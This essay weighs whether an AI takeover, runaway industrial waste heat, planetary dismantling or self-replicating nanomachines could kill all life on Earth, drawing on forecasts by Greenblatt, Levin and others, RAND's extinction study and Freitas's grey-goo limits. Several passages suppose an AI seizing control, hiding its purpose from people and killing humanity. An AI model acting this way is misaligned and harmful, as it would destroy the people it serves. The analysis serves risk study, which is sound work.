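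His estimates of what the system would lose by showing each kind of mercy are more useful for judging whether all life would die. The table combines the delays he gave with the rate at which reachable space shrinks.

| What the AI preserves | Delay to its expansion | Share of reachable space lost | What stays alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| An Earth fit to live on | Under 3 years, probably under 1 | At most about 1 in 2 billion | Surface and deep life |
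| People in shelters | Probably under a month | About 1 in 70 billion | People, with their food and microbes |
| Digital copies of people | Similar or less | About 1 in 70 billion or less | Possibly nothing |

Redwood Research writes that an AI with only a slight motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in a shelter. The argument that an AI would spare people therefore may not extend to life on the surface.

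John Clark Levin disagreed with Greenblatt in 2026. Levin expects a superintelligence to kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant kept as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people die, and a 63% chance that fewer than 1% do. These figures cover every outcome, including those in which no AI takes over. If an AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die.

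He gives four reasons. People who saw the oceans starting to boil would fight back, so an AI would either lose or have a motive to kill them all. Armies, hospitals and power grids hold deaths down until they fail, and then deaths rise very quickly. Only a narrow range of power and intent would kill about half of humanity, much as few air crashes kill about half of the passengers. And misbehaving AIs have so far often been irrational, so a future one might turn on humanity even if doing so would greatly harm it.

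Levin's 89% is less informative than it looks, because he seems to have counted as takeovers only the cases in which more than 1% of people die. On that count, if half of humanity died on average in his middle group, his figures would give 29 + 4 = 33 points of deaths over 37 points of probability, which is 89%. Greenblatt allows for takeovers that kill almost no one, so the two estimates measure slightly different things.

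All these numbers are personal guesses. Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort, and in the later discussion he raised his estimate from about 25% to 35% for the chance that industrial growth would kill most people.

### Whether slight caring survives optimisation

A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a slight share of your resources. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. If there are a few billion large galaxies within reach, the AI would lose roughly one of them by delaying a year. An AI that compared a living Earth with a whole galaxy might always choose the galaxy, even if it were a tiny fraction of the AI's wealth.

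The same reader offered a toy model. Suppose that an AI chooses somewhat randomly among options with values u₁, u₂ and so on, and picks a preserved Earth, with value u_E, with probability

p = exp(u_E) / Σ exp(uᵢ).

If a single choice by the AI decides whether to preserve the Earth, the Earth survives with probability p. But if preserving it takes a long plan, the AI could abandon the plan at any step. With n independent choices, the probability falls to pⁿ, so a one-in-ten chance per choice becomes one in ten billion after ten choices. A preference the AI shows when answering a quick question could therefore have almost no effect on what it does over a long project.

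Greenblatt answered that he meant a different sort of caring, in which an AI would give a billionth of its resources to something even after learning how much it had. He pointed out that people can be like this, and he thinks even fairly strict utilitarians would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy. The reader agreed that this describes some common human behaviour and would suit a mind made of many subagents that share control, but thought it a poor fit for a typical AI trained by reinforcement learning. Greenblatt later gave only a 35% chance that AIs would, for their own reasons, use even one ten-billionth of their resources to keep humans alive.

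The reader seems right that the size of an AI's preference tells us little until we know its form. The toy model is less convincing, because it treats each choice as independent, and an AI could decide once and build the decision into its plans. The model also gives a different answer for life that needs no help. Leaving microbes alone in deep rock takes no plan, while taking the planet apart would be a very long project with many chances to stop. But destruction is irreversible, so if the AI kept reconsidering what to do with the Earth, the planet would survive only if the AI decided to spare it every time.

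If a slight preference is enough to decide what happens to the Earth, it could also cause harm. An AI might slightly prefer to make the planet more beautiful or more productive by some measure that gives no value to living things.

### Whether the preference would extend to microbes

The essay *If we go extinct due to misaligned AI*, posted by the pseudonymous writer plex in May 2024, applies the persistence argument to nature as a whole. In the comments, plex estimated a less than 0.1% chance that nature would survive if AI wiped out humanity. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt put the chance at about 1%, partly because his own model of the problem might be wrong, and said he was not confident that plex's number was too low. Greenblatt argued that human extinction was unlikely even after an AI takeover, and gave no odds for nature.

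Cotton-Barratt described how people might die and nature survive. Conservation matters to many people and might be a fairly simple goal for an AI to pick up, and one planet would be a tiny part of what the AI could eventually have. It might kill humans because it could not safely take power while they lived, then spare the forests because they posed no threat. If a few people survived, he thought nature's chances of surviving were much higher, in the tens of percent.

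The estimates of 0.1% and 1% differ tenfold, but both writers expected nature to be lost in nearly every case where everyone had died. Both meant nature in a broad sense. Cotton-Barratt thought it would most likely not "meaningfully survive", which could still be true if the only life left was methanogens two kilometres underground. A surviving forest would mean that the Earth was not sterile, so if plex and Cotton-Barratt are right about nature, their figures are lower limits on the chance that some life survives.

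A preference for conservation might not cover microbes, especially if an AI learned it from people. The IUCN Red List, the main international list of threatened species, leaves out bacteria. In another discussion of his estimates, Christiano wrote that many other animals would very probably die if humans did, and that he had not really thought about insects. People do sometimes pay to protect microbes, however, mainly to study them. Space agencies spend far more than $100,000 a year cleaning spacecraft bound for Mars, partly to avoid contaminating anything that might live there.

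An AI with the same scientific interest might not need living microbes. It could keep frozen samples, or only the microbes' genomes, and use the rock for something else. One reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* made a similar point about humans by noting that a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet.

An AI that kept humans alive would also keep some microbes alive, because each person carries tens of trillions of bacteria. People in a shelter would probably also need crops or other organisms to eat. If the shelter were on the Earth, the planet would not be sterile. However, the AI could move its shelters into space, or keep digital copies of people, which would need neither bacteria nor food.

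An AI that cares about more species may have to do more to spare them. Another reader noted that an AI that valued whales and chimpanzees as much as people would have to protect whole ecosystems, and Greenblatt accepted the point. This applies to surface life but hardly at all to the deep biosphere. An AI could cover every continent with factories and still spare life a couple of kilometres down, as long as it didn't take the planet apart or keep the surface very hot for tens of thousands of years.

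### How hard it would be to kill everyone

The argument from ability is popular among forecasters. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* quotes a participant in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, who thought the most common argument against extinction by AI was that killing nearly everyone would be very hard.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 study from the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat of human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explained in Scientific American that he worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction, because some people would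 survive it.

"On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence" examines whether an AI could wipe out humanity through nuclear war, engineered disease or deliberate climate change. It concludes that nuclear war would probably not be enough, even if an AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, because people are too spread out and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. It describes disease as a plausible threat, but even a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. Communities that isolated themselves would be the main obstacle to extinction by disease. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, though much stronger greenhouse gases could in principle make the whole surface uninhabitable for people.

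Vermeer's team also concluded that an AI could do any of this only if it aimed for extinction, controlled the relevant weapons or industry, persuaded people to help while hiding its purpose, and kept operating after society had collapsed. They judged extinction immensely hard to bring about but not impossible. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes more guarded wording from the report itself, which gives no likelihood for extinction but does not rule it out.

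Vermeer writes that none of RAND's scenarios could happen by accident. That is true of the three the team chose, but Soares and Greenblatt are mainly worried about deaths an AI would cause without intending to, as a side effect of industry growing without limit. RAND's scenarios involved an AI using known methods in a world that people still ran. Its findings are good evidence about an AI not much more capable than its makers, but much weaker evidence about a superintelligence with its own factories.

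The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that campaigns on existential risks, replied that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people and led the country to surrender. Once an AI had control, the group argued, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. In a later comment, the group mentioned billions of years.

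Control bears on extinction, although one reader objected that RAND had asked only about extinction. Isolated communities are a serious obstacle to an AI that has to act quickly and in secret, but much less so if it can spend centuries looking for them. The Dutch example shows how easily an invader can win control, but not that the winner will then exterminate the losers. Most conquerors have wanted living subjects. An AI might not need any, but whether it would exterminate people would then depend on its motives, which RAND had deliberately set aside.

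No current AI could sterilise the Earth. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear.

### From killing people to killing everything

Neither RAND nor its critics discussed microbes, so applying their arguments to all life is inference. None of RAND's three methods seems able to sterilise the Earth. Nuclear war would do its damage at and near the surface. A disease that spreads among people would not harm methanogens, and no known pathogen infects every kind of organism. According to Vermeer, the strongest greenhouse gases last for hundreds or thousands of years. That is too short for the heat to reach most of the deep biosphere, so an AI would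 have to keep replacing the gases for far longer than it would take to kill every human.

Microbes also vastly outnumber people and can reproduce alone, whereas humanity might need a few thousand survivors to recover.

Levin's reasons for expecting either very few deaths or nearly total extinction mostly do not apply to microbes either. An AI might exterminate people because they fought back, but microbes in deep rock would not resist. Only his fear of an irrational AI bent on destroying everything extends easily to all life.

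Unlimited time would help an AI sterilise the Earth more than better weapons would, because deep life is protected mainly by how slowly heat reaches it. But the AI would not have billions of years, because the brightening Sun will probably sterilise the planet first. It would also need a reason to keep the planet hot for a hundred thousand years, or to dismantle it. Greenblatt's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction covers only the first 300 years after a takeover. That is far too short for heat to kill the deep biosphere, so the estimate implies very little about sterilisation unless the AI takes the planet apart.

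An AI would give up very little by leaving the Earth whole. The Earth has about three millionths of the Sun's mass, and Greenblatt estimates that even a whole star is far less than 10⁻²⁰ of the resources an AI could eventually reach. The main drawback would be the delay if the AI had to get its early building material from somewhere less convenient. A very slight preference for leaving the Earth whole could therefore save the deep biosphere, even if it came only from curiosity about the planet's geology. An AI with no such preference would take the planet apart if the material was worth more to it than the energy needed to lift that material into space.

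## How much energy it takes, and who could supply it

Boiling away the Earth's oceans would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, as much energy as humanity would use in nearly six million years at today's rate. A large enough asteroid would deliver that much at once. Industry could only supply it gradually, while the planet kept losing heat to space, so for an engineered system the rate of heating matters more than the total.

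### One scale for natural and engineered causes

Sloan and colleagues calculated that heating the oceans would take 5.6 × 10²⁶ joules, and the figure for the oceans adds about 3 × 10²⁷ for turning the water to steam. The world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads hold about 10¹⁹ joules if they average 200 kilotons each, which is a rough guess, at 4.2 × 10¹² joules per kiloton. An asteroid like the one that made the Chicxulub crater, with a mass of 1 to 3.5 × 10¹⁵ kg and a speed of 20 km per second, would carry 2 to 7 × 10²³ joules. The Earth absorbs 3.9 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, based on 240 watts for each of its 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. The figures for fuel and human energy use come from *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026).

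| Source or task | Joules | Compared with vaporising the oceans |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear warheads | 10¹⁹ | 1/360,000,000 |
| A year of human energy use | 6.3 × 10²⁰ | 1/5,700,000 |
| Chicxulub impact | About 4 × 10²³ | 1/9,000 |
| All coal, oil, gas and uranium resources | 6.4 × 10²³ | 1/5,600 |
| A year of absorbed sunlight | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | 1/930 |
| Vaporising the oceans | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 1 |
| Impact of a 710 km asteroid | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 34 |
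| Lifting the top 5 km of crust into space | 4.3 × 10²⁹ | 120 |
| Fusing all the deuterium in the oceans | 1.6 × 10³¹ | 4,400 |
| Taking the planet apart | 2.2 × 10³² | 62,000 |
| A year of the Sun's whole output | 1.2 × 10³⁴ | 3,300,000 |

Citron and Stewart expect a 710 km asteroid to vaporise the oceans. It needs 34 times the energy required to vaporise them because only about 4% of its energy would end up in the hot atmosphere.

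A nuclear war would release far too little energy to sterilise the Earth. If every warhead went off in the sea, the oceans would warm by about two millionths of a degree. The heat from burning all the coal, oil, gas and uranium would warm them by a tenth of a degree, though the carbon dioxide would warm them much more. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, is the only fuel in the table that could supply enough energy. The oceans contain enough deuterium to boil them away thousands of times over, if someone could extract and fuse it all.

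### The waste heat that would tip the planet

The Earth absorbs around 240 watts of sunlight per square metre, according to *The Runaway Greenhouse* (2012). Published values for the runaway limit, the most heat a wet planet can lose, include 282 and 291 watts per square metre. Haqq-Misra, Wolf and Kopparapu (2026) found about 295 in *Validation of Habitable Zone Limits with a New Radiative–Convective Equilibrium Climate Model*. Waste heat would therefore have to add 42 to 55 watts per square metre to reach the limit.

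*Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's current energy use at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. Reaching the limit would therefore take roughly 1,000 to 1,400 times as much energy as the world uses now.

The subtraction probably overstates what is needed, because a warmer, wetter Earth absorbs more sunlight. Haqq-Misra and colleagues treat the atmosphere as a single vertical column, and in their model the runaway begins when sunlight increases by 7.1%. At that point the surface is at about 52°C, and only enough water has evaporated to cover the globe to a depth of 1.4 metres. Their figures imply that a planet in that state would absorb about 275 watts per square metre of today's sunlight instead of 240, so another 20 watts of waste heat would be enough to start the runaway.

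A single-column model has no dry regions, which let out a lot of heat on the real Earth. Air rises in the tropics, loses its water as rain and sinks over the subtropics, where there is less vapour to stop heat escaping to space. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013), in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets*, included these dry regions in the three-dimensional model behind their threshold of 10% more sunlight. Clouds added to the warming in their model by forming higher up and trapping more heat. Other models treat clouds differently, which is probably why the thresholds collected in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) range from 10% to over 21% more sunlight.

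| Method | Extra sunlight at the threshold | Equivalent waste heat (W/m²) | Multiple of today's energy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | Not used | 42–55 | 1,000–1,400 |
| Haqq-Misra and colleagues, column model | 7.1% | 20 | 500 |
| Leconte and colleagues, three dimensions | 10% | 24 | 600 |
| Highest threshold in Abbot and Malani | Over 21% | Over 50 | Over 1,250 |

A thousandfold increase is therefore a fair estimate, though half that might be enough. All of this assumes that heat released at the ground has the same effect as sunlight. Astronomers make the same assumption about planets heated inside by the squeezing and stretching of their star's gravity. In *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026), this tidal heat can push a planet over the limit when sunlight alone would leave it below.

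How much the planet heats up also depends on the source of the energy. Fusion adds to the heat the planet gets from the Sun, but Balbi and Lingam point out that solar panels on the ground add heat only to the extent that they absorb light the Earth would have reflected. Clouds and air do most of the reflecting, so even perfectly black panels beneath them could add only about 25 watts per square metre, which is close to the lowest thresholds. If the panels could end all reflection, the planet would absorb 340 watts per square metre and go well past the limit. To add far more than 25 watts, an industry would need fusion or power beamed down from space.

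### How long the oceans would take to boil

Crossing the limit would not boil the oceans quickly. One extra watt per square metre over the whole Earth adds up to 1.6 × 10²² joules a year, so the time needed is about

t = 224,000 / F years,

where F is the imbalance, in watts per square metre, between the heat the planet gains and the heat it loses.

Chaverot, Bolmont and Turbet (2023), in *First exploration of the runaway greenhouse transition with a GCM*, ran a three-dimensional climate model past the start of a runaway. The energy imbalance never went much above 25 watts per square metre and settled at about 12, though it reached about 80 under stronger sunlight. By the formula, oceans like the Earth's would take about 19,000 years to boil away at 12 watts, 9,000 at 25 and 2,800 at 80. As a rough check, the model took more than a century to evaporate 1.5 bar of water (one bar is about today's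 air pressure). The oceans would make 273 bar, so at that rate they would take more than 18,000 years to evaporate.

Chaverot and colleagues also tested whether a runaway could be reversed. They started one with 400 watts of sunlight per square metre, let the surface reach 96°C and then reduced the sunlight. At 375 watts the planet kept warming, but at 350 the vapour condensed and the planet returned to a stable, temperate climate. The Earth gets about 341. If machines pushed the Earth into a runaway and then stopped, it would probably recover, at least while most of the ocean was still liquid. The model could not handle an atmosphere containing the whole ocean.

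To kill the deep biosphere, the machines would have to keep the surface hot for roughly another 100,000 years. A steam-covered planet loses little more heat as its surface warms, so keeping it hot takes about as much power as pushing it past the limit. At 55 watts per square metre, 100,000 years of heating would take 9 × 10²⁸ joules, less than 1% of the energy in the oceans' deuterium. Keeping the reactors working for that long, about twenty times as long as cities have existed, would be harder than fuelling them.

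### What steady growth would do

Human energy use has typically grown by 2 to 3% a year over the past century. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), uses 2.3%, a rate that multiplies energy use by ten every hundred years. A thousandfold increase would then take 300 years. Abbot and Malani get about the same time whether the runaway starts at 10% or 21% more sunlight, because doubling the threshold adds only 30 years.

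Murphy himself gives just over 400 years for the surface to reach 100°C. He calculates its temperature, in kelvin, as

T = [(F(1 − α) + p) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33,

where F is the sunlight at the top of the atmosphere, α the share reflected, p four times the waste heat per square metre, σ the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat, and 33 an allowance for greenhouse gases. In this equation the Earth always radiates more as it warms, so boiling takes about 13,000 times today's energy use. In current climate models moist air blocks the extra radiation, and the trouble starts about a century earlier. Nachtrieb and Smith use a similar equation and find that 15% growth, roughly the recent rate for AI's electricity demand, would bring the Earth to boiling point in 67 years if all energy use grew that fast. The runaway threshold would come after about 50.

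Balbi and Lingam estimate that a planet would become uninhabitable within 1,000 years if its energy use grew by about 1% a year. They count from the start of industrial growth and assume a planet at the cold outer edge of the zone where water can stay liquid, so the figure is an upper limit. Surface life would suffer much sooner. They cite modelling in which rapid warming of about 6°C might be enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide.

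None of these writers forecasts that people will boil the oceans. Murphy calls such extrapolation absurd and uses it to argue that growth in energy use must end. That growth might end without anyone hitting a limit. Abbot and Malani found that power use grew by 2.07% a year between 1965 and 2020, while population grew by 1.54%. With a constant population and all else equal, power use would have grown by only 0.53% a year. They say growth at that rate would delay the runaway for 1,500 to 2,000 years, although their own formula gives about 1,300 to 1,400. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) considers ten possible versions of human technology a thousand years from now, and some use less energy than today's.

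### Growth without people

A falling birth rate would not slow an industry that built its own workers. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a self-described rough research note, sets out three stages of accelerating growth. AI first directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the robot industry can copy itself about once a year using present-day physical technology. The last stage relies on nanotechnology, machines that build things on a very small scale, and would be faster still.

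Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, reached a similar rate by a different method. His *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) uses standard data on US industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means an AI that can do the mental work people do. *How fast is post-AGI growth*, Forethought's interview with Binder, describes the result as holding even under heavy regulation.

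Robot production now grows much more slowly, doubling about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. Output can't rise much above the current trend until new factories open, and a shortage of high-precision gears limits humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times what factories make now. If each of those robots drew a kilowatt, a year's production would use half a gigawatt, or one part in 40,000 of the world's energy. The faster estimates assume that AI has already taken over designing and running factories, so these figures don't refute them, but they do show how far industry is from that starting point.

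The times in the table are counted from today's total energy use. An automated industry that started with 1% of that energy use would need almost seven more doublings.

| Growth in energy use | Years to 1,000 times today's | Years to the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 690 | 3,100 |
| 2% a year | 350 | 1,500 |
| 3% a year | 230 | 1,000 |
| 15% a year | 50 | 220 |
| Doubling every 3 years, like robot production now | 30 | 130 |
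| Doubling every year | 10 | 44 |

The estimates by Binder and by Davidson and Hadshar are of how fast industry could grow from roughly its current size, so they are a poor guide to how fast it would grow by the tenth doubling. Energy use might also grow more slowly than output, as it has in the human economy. But if energy use kept doubling every year on the ground, industry would have released enough heat to vaporise the oceans after about 22 years. By then it would be giving off about 160,000 watts per square metre, and the Earth's surface would have to be about 1,000°C to radiate that away. The machines would almost certainly have failed before then.

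Heat therefore limits industry on the Earth as well as life. A system that depended on anything like today's electronics would have to keep its energy use on the planet below about a thousand times the present level and move any excess elsewhere. It might still overshoot, because industry that doubled every year would grow from an eighth of the limit to the limit in three years. Competing systems might also each gain by growing, even though the heat harmed them all. Binder's interview with Forethought covers why competition makes it hard for anyone to hold back. An overshoot that wrecked the machines could kill most surface life, but the planet would then cool long before the heat could reach deep microbes.

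### Removing the crust, or the whole planet

An engineered system could also destroy deep life by removing the rock it lives in. Five kilometres down, most rock is already too hot for any known microbe, so stripping away that much would remove nearly all of the deep biosphere. The top 5 km has a volume of about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ cubic metres and, at 2,700 kg per cubic metre, a mass of 6.9 × 10²¹ kg. Lifting a mass m from the surface to where the Earth's gravity no longer holds it takes

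E = mgR,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared, and R is the Earth's radius, 6.37 million metres. That is 62 million joules per kilogram, and 4.3 × 10²⁹ joules in all.

For the whole planet, each layer is easier to lift than the one before, because less mass remains to pull it back. Adding up the layers of a uniform sphere gives

E = 3GM² / 5R = 2.2 × 10³² joules,

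where G is the gravitational constant and M the Earth's mass. The real Earth has a dense core, which raises the figure by about a tenth.

| Task | Using all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | Using the Sun's whole output |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting the top 5 km of crust | 79,000 years | 19 minutes |
| Taking the planet apart | 41 million years | About a week |

These are minimum times, since any real machine would lose some of its power as heat. If a system removed the crust in one year and released a tenth of the energy at the surface as waste heat, the ground would reach more than 2,000°C. Fast dismantling would therefore kill everything well before it was complete.

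A system limited to the sunlight that reaches the Earth would take almost as long to strip the crust as surface heat would take to kill deep life. Deuterium in the oceans could supply 37 times the energy needed to strip the crust, but only about 7% of the energy needed to dismantle the planet. A system that had enclosed the Sun would have enough energy for either task.

### Why it would bother

*Prediction*, a forum post about uncontrollable AI, argues that any such system would cover the Earth with computers, whatever its final goal, because more computing would help it to plan. The heat from the computers would then make life nearly impossible. A commenter replied that the Earth is a poor place for computers, because they work better cold and a sphere has less surface from which to lose heat than any other shape of the same volume. Computers orbiting the Sun, the commenter added, would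 have plenty of energy and could use material from asteroids.

The author answered that covering the Earth would still be a step on the way, and that the planet's internal heat could power the computers in place of sunlight. That heat is too weak to replace sunlight. Balbi and Lingam put the heat from radioactive decay inside the Earth at 0.074 watts per square metre, about twice what humanity uses and a three-thousandth of the sunlight the planet absorbs. The first point is more convincing, because the factories, mines and power lines a new system would use are already on Earth.

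Abbot and Malani note that waste heat stops being a problem for the Earth if industry moves into space. Some companies already want to move some of their industry there. Nachtrieb and Smith (Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin) report that SpaceX has applied to launch a constellation of AI data centres. If AI's demand for energy keeps growing, they consider collecting solar power in space the obvious next step.

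Raw material is also easier to get elsewhere. The Moon has about ten times the mass of the Earth's top 5 km, and lifting a kilogram off the Moon takes less than a twentieth of the energy needed to lift it off the Earth. A system that needed a lot of rock and metal in space would have good reason to start with the Moon. It would turn to the Earth only if it needed nearly all the material in the solar system, and then a week of the Sun's output would be a small amount of energy to use for 6 × 10²⁴ kg.

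The likelihood of sterilisation by any of these routes depends on how far growth goes and where it happens, which can partly be measured. The most useful number would be the doubling time of an industry that makes nearly all of its own parts, including the factories and precision gears that now limit robot production. It would also help to know whether energy use keeps pace with output once machines do the work, and whether computers in orbit become cheaper than those on the ground before waste heat becomes a serious problem. If orbit does become cheaper by then, growth could continue for a very long time without heating the Earth. None of these measurements could show whether a system with the Sun's whole output would leave the Earth intact.

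## Whether self-copying machines or organisms could displace all life

A self-replicator is a machine or organism that copies itself from materials around it. It could start out weighing almost nothing, because each copy would take energy and matter from its surroundings, and the biosphere is rich in both. By contrast, an asteroid has to bring its energy with it, and an industry has to build power stations before it can heat a planet.

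Self-copying agents are alarming because their numbers can double repeatedly. A bacterium weighs roughly 10⁻¹⁵ kg and the surface biosphere roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ kg, so one bacterium's descendants would outweigh all other life on the surface after about 101 doublings, or 34 hours at 20 minutes per doubling. No bacterium has come close to this in nearly four billion years, because bacteria run out of food, foul their surroundings and get eaten. An engineered replicator could displace other life only if it escaped these limits or met them much later.

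### From Drexler to Freitas

The engineer Eric Drexler raised the danger in *Engines of Creation* (1986), the book that made nanotechnology famous. He imagined artificial plants, with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the day, crowding out real plants with inedible foliage. He also imagined tough artificial bacteria that could eat anything and reduce the biosphere "to dust in a matter of days". People came to call this grey goo, though Drexler pointed out that the machines need not be grey or gooey, and meant that a replicator could outcompete every living thing for resources and still be less interesting than crabgrass.

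Robert Freitas, a researcher at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, was the first to work out the limits in detail, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). The paper uses the word ecophagy for the consumption of the biosphere by self-replicating machines. Freitas thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because building one would take long, deliberate work.

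Freitas analysed only the surface biosphere. He excluded rock because it contains too little energy to run the machines and, by weight, about a thousandth as much carbon as living things. Even his fastest scenarios therefore cover only the loss of surface life and don't address whether microbes kilometres underground would be killed.

### Energy, elements and regrowth

Living matter would be useful to a replicator as both building material and fuel. Freitas estimated that burning what grows on a square metre of land would yield about ten times the energy that the same area receives from a day's sunlight. Nate Soares gave the same ratio from memory. Oxygen would not run short, because burning a mass of sugar equal to that of the whole biosphere would use only about 0.5% of the oxygen in the air.

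Self-copying machines could also run short of materials or fuel. Living matter is about 23% carbon, so machines made mostly of carbon could turn at most that share of it into copies, leaving the rest as lifeless sludge. Freitas also compared the elements in some paper designs with those in living things and the Earth's crust. Sulphur was the scarcest relative to what the designs needed, and waiting for enough of it could make copying up to 41 times slower. Diamond-like machines would also hold more chemical energy than the matter they were made from, so they might run out of fuel before they had finished converting it.

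Slow machines would also have to outpace new plant growth. Freitas estimated that this would require removing between 0.4% and 10% of the biosphere's mass each year. The range is wide because nobody knew how strongly plants would respond.

### How heat would slow the machines

Freitas considered waste heat a tighter limit than any of these. Every chemical step the machines carried out would release some, and if they worked too fast, they would burn or boil the matter they were feeding on. He estimated the shortest time in which they could finish the job without exceeding a chosen surface temperature T as

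t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S),

where E is the heat they release, R the Earth's radius, ε how well the surface radiates (he used 0.97), σ the constant that relates temperature to radiated heat, and S the sunlight reaching the Earth, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts. The bottom line of the fraction is the heat the planet can lose beyond what it gets from the Sun.

Freitas took the biosphere to weigh 5 × 10¹⁵ kg and assumed that converting each kilogram would release 100 million joules. That gives an E of 5 × 10²³ joules, about a thousandth of the energy needed to heat the oceans to boiling point. Without the machines, the equation gives a surface temperature of 8°C. If the machines warmed the surface by 4°C, the planet would lose an extra 10¹⁶ watts, or 20 watts per square metre, and would take 5 × 10⁷ seconds to shed the heat. Ecophagy with 4°C of warming would therefore take about 20 months, which is Freitas's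 best-known result.

Freitas's biomass figure is now out of date. He assumed 1,100 billion tonnes of living carbon, but Bar-On and colleagues found about 476 billion on land and in the sea. Using their figure cuts the time from 20 months to about nine.

The equation leaves out greenhouse gases, which would add to the warming, and heat uptake by the oceans, which would reduce it, so the 4°C may not be far wrong. Spread through the top 70 metres of the sea, 5 × 10²³ joules would warm the water by just under 5°C if no heat escaped to space. Twenty watts per square metre is also about the waste heat needed to start a runaway greenhouse in the most sensitive of the climate models compared earlier. But the machines would finish within two years, and boiling away the oceans at that rate would take about 11,000 years. In 20 months the warmth would get only about seven metres into solid rock.

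A larger problem is that, by Freitas's own figures, burning everything alive would release only about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the energy he assumed the machines would use. He noted that chemical energy alone might not be enough for the machines to finish, but his heat equation doesn't allow for this. The other four-fifths would have to come mainly from sunlight, and the equation already includes all sunlight as heat. So the extra heat would be at most 10²³ joules, which the planet could lose in about four months with the same 4°C of warming.

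Collecting the sunlight would take longer than that. Freitas estimated that no more than about 10 million joules of visible light fall on a square metre each day. Even perfect collectors covering all the land would need about nine months to gather 4 × 10²³ joules, and real ones would need years. If the machines used as much energy as Freitas supposed, energy supply would therefore limit them more than heat would, but neither would limit them for long if they needed far less.

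### Would anyone have time to stop them?

Freitas concluded that people would have time to respond. Machines that copied themselves quickly would run hot enough for satellites to detect, and slower ones would take so long that people could find them with other kinds of monitoring. He recommended a moratorium on machines that forage and copy themselves, constant infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, and research on defences.

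Within days, the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney replied on a mailing list in *Freitas on Gray Goo* (Finney, 2000). He praised the numbers but not the conclusion. He thought the 20-month scenario made no sense because it assumed that the machines would keep the planet cool to avoid notice while they consumed it. People would notice the loss of New York even if the planet did not warm.

He also questioned the 100 million joules. Freitas had taken the figure from designs in which saving energy was not a priority, and he had also reported a theoretical minimum a thousand times lower. Finney tried 10 million joules per kilogram on another of Freitas's scenarios, in which the Earth's average temperature rises to 27°C and the process takes seven months. The time fell to about three weeks. (The seven months seems to count the heat twice. Freitas's equation gives just under four months for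 all of it, and so about 11 days in Finney's version.)

| Living matter consumed | Energy per kilogram | Heat released (joules) | Time with 4°C of warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas's estimate | 100 million joules | 5 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| Modern estimate, surface only | 100 million joules | 2 × 10²³ | 9 months |
| Freitas's estimate | 10 million joules (Finney) | 5 × 10²² | 2 months |
| Modern estimate, surface only | 10 million joules (Finney) | 2 × 10²² | Under 4 weeks |

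Finney defended the lower figure by arguing that green plants need only 38 million joules per kilogram, so Freitas was assuming machines less efficient than plants. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because 38 million joules is almost exactly the energy stored in sugar per kilogram of carbon, and plants waste far more sunlight than that in storing it. Still, nobody knows how efficient such machines could be, and the time available for a defence depends directly on their efficiency.

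Finney's best objection was that detecting the machines would not by itself stop them. Freitas had imagined a defence that inspected every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney thought this would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, and that grey goo could have destroyed the world "ten times over" before anyone built it. Yudkowsky (2000) agreed in a reply, adding that people cannot reliably protect their own computers, where they control every byte, so they should not expect to win such a contest in the physical world. He also expected nanotechnology to produce more ordinary weapons first, which people would have to survive before grey goo became a danger.

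Freitas's work therefore supports a physical limit on how fast self-copying machines could displace life, which applies whatever people do. It offers little reassurance that life would survive, because his defences depend on technology that does not exist and that people would need to have ready in time.

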